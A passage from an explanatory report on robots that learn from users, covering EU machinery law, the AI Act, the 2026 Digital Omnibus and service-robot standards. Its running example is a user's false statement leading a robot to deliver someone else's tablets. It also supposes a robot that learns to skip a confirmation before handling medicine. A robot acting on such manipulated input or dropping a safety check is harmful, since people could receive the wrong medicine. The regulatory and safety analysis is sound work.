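The first two harms are physical, and sensors can measure most of what matters. The last two depend on facts about people, and the robot may have learned those facts from the same conversation that misled it.

Designers can sometimes make such a fact checkable by storing it somewhere users can't change. A nurse or pharmacist could keep a list of who takes which medicine, and the robot could scan the label on the box and apply a fixed rule:

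`deliver(medicine, person) only if prescribed(medicine, person)`

This would stop the delivery to Nate, whatever Ellen had told the robot. It wouldn't stop the robot from bringing Bob a second dose an hour after his first, unless the list also recorded doses. No comparable list exists for half a curry, so the robot has to ask in that case.

A broader rule would forbid the robot to handle medicine at all. That might suit an office, where Bob can walk to the kitchen himself, but a robot that never brings medicine could also harm someone who can't get out of bed.

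### What European machinery law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Machines that entered the market lawfully under the old directive before that date can stay on sale.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before they sell it. If the machine will change through learning, the assessment must cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the intended changes. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions and prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether they come from the machine or its operators, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

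This is close to the split between goals and limits. A robot may learn new words, but it must not learn to exceed a speed limit. The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its "defined task and movement space", and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.

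The Regulation also requires an outside body to take part in assessing any system that performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety layer fixed while the robot's vocabulary grows. However, the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that learned from data before release and hasn't changed since.

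The Regulation's requirements are less clear in the case of Bob's tablets. It defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", which includes the wrong medicine. On a broad reading, Ellen's false statement became a rule that could lead to a hazardous situation, so the manufacturer should have prevented the robot from adopting it. On a narrower reading, the ban covers only settings of the control system, such as speed limits. The narrower reading seems more natural, because the ban appears in a section on control systems, next to requirements about stopping and falling parts. But a careful manufacturer that sells a robot to carry medicine should still consider wrong deliveries, because it has a separate duty to assess foreseeable hazards.

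Another provision, which could help more directly, requires a self-evolving machine to communicate, where relevant, what it is going to do and why, in a way its operators understand. If the robot said, "I'm bringing you the white box because Ellen told me it's yours," Nate would have a chance to notice the mistake.

### The AI Act and the change made in 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. The high-risk category includes AI responsible for safety in certain products. The Act's preamble describes monitoring after sale as a way to deal more quickly with the risks of continued learning.

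Article 15 requires developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or to reduce it as far as possible. The office robot would be in such a loop if it learned from every exchange in which someone asked for a planner and accepted a calendar.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified. But for a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Under a rule like this, a manufacturer could declare that its robot will learn new names for rooms and objects. If the robot also learned to skip a confirmation before handling medicine, that change would fall outside the declaration.

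Neither article will apply directly to most robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, removed machinery from the products that must follow the Act's high-risk rules directly. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

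The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect. The list includes Article 15, so the rule on feedback loops should carry over, along with duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. It doesn't include Article 43, but the Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification, which also excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned. An unplanned change counts only if it creates or increases a risk and requires new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Learning the wrong owner for a box of tablets is unlikely to meet that definition.

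These were the dates as they stood in December 2026:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products still directly covered | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

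The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 43, but the article has little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply. So in December 2026, a manufacturer doesn't yet have to meet any of these specific requirements on learning.

### Whether a household robot is covered

Almost any robot meets the Machinery Regulation's basic definition of machinery, which is an assembly of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part. But the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage electrical products or radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the Regulation excludes it if it is also a household appliance.

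The Regulation excludes household appliances but doesn't define the term. A robot vacuum cleaner probably counts as one, but a humanoid that cooks, carries laundry and looks after someone's medicine is harder to classify. The office robot is also hard to classify, because the Regulation excludes "ordinary office machinery", a description that fits a photocopier better than a robot that delivers coffee. Research machines for temporary use in laboratories are exempt too, which probably covers some of the robots in the experiments.

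The AI Act could still apply to an excluded home robot. Radio equipment remains in the group of products that the Act covers directly, so Articles 15 and 43 could apply to a Wi-Fi robot even though they don't apply to an industrial arm. They would usually apply only if the robot's AI is a safety component and the robot needs an assessment by an outside body.

That condition may not cover the part of the robot that learns language. The Omnibus says in its preamble that AI intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function. A manufacturer could describe the robot's memory of who owns what as intended solely for user assistance. The shield that keeps the arm away from Nate would then receive more legal scrutiny than the memory that caused the robot to bring him Bob's tablets.

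### Service-robot standards

Manufacturers often use technical standards to show that they meet general legal requirements. The main international safety standard for service robots is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. It addresses hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, which could include a wrong delivery, whether or not learning caused the error.

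In June 2026, ISO listed a revised edition of the standard as a final draft in the approval phase. It covers service robots for personal and commercial use. ISO's summary emphasises physical contact between people and robots, and functional safety, meaning safety that depends on control systems working correctly. The summary doesn't mention learning from users, so a manufacturer that wants an accepted way to test what its robot learns from conversation would probably need to look elsewhere.
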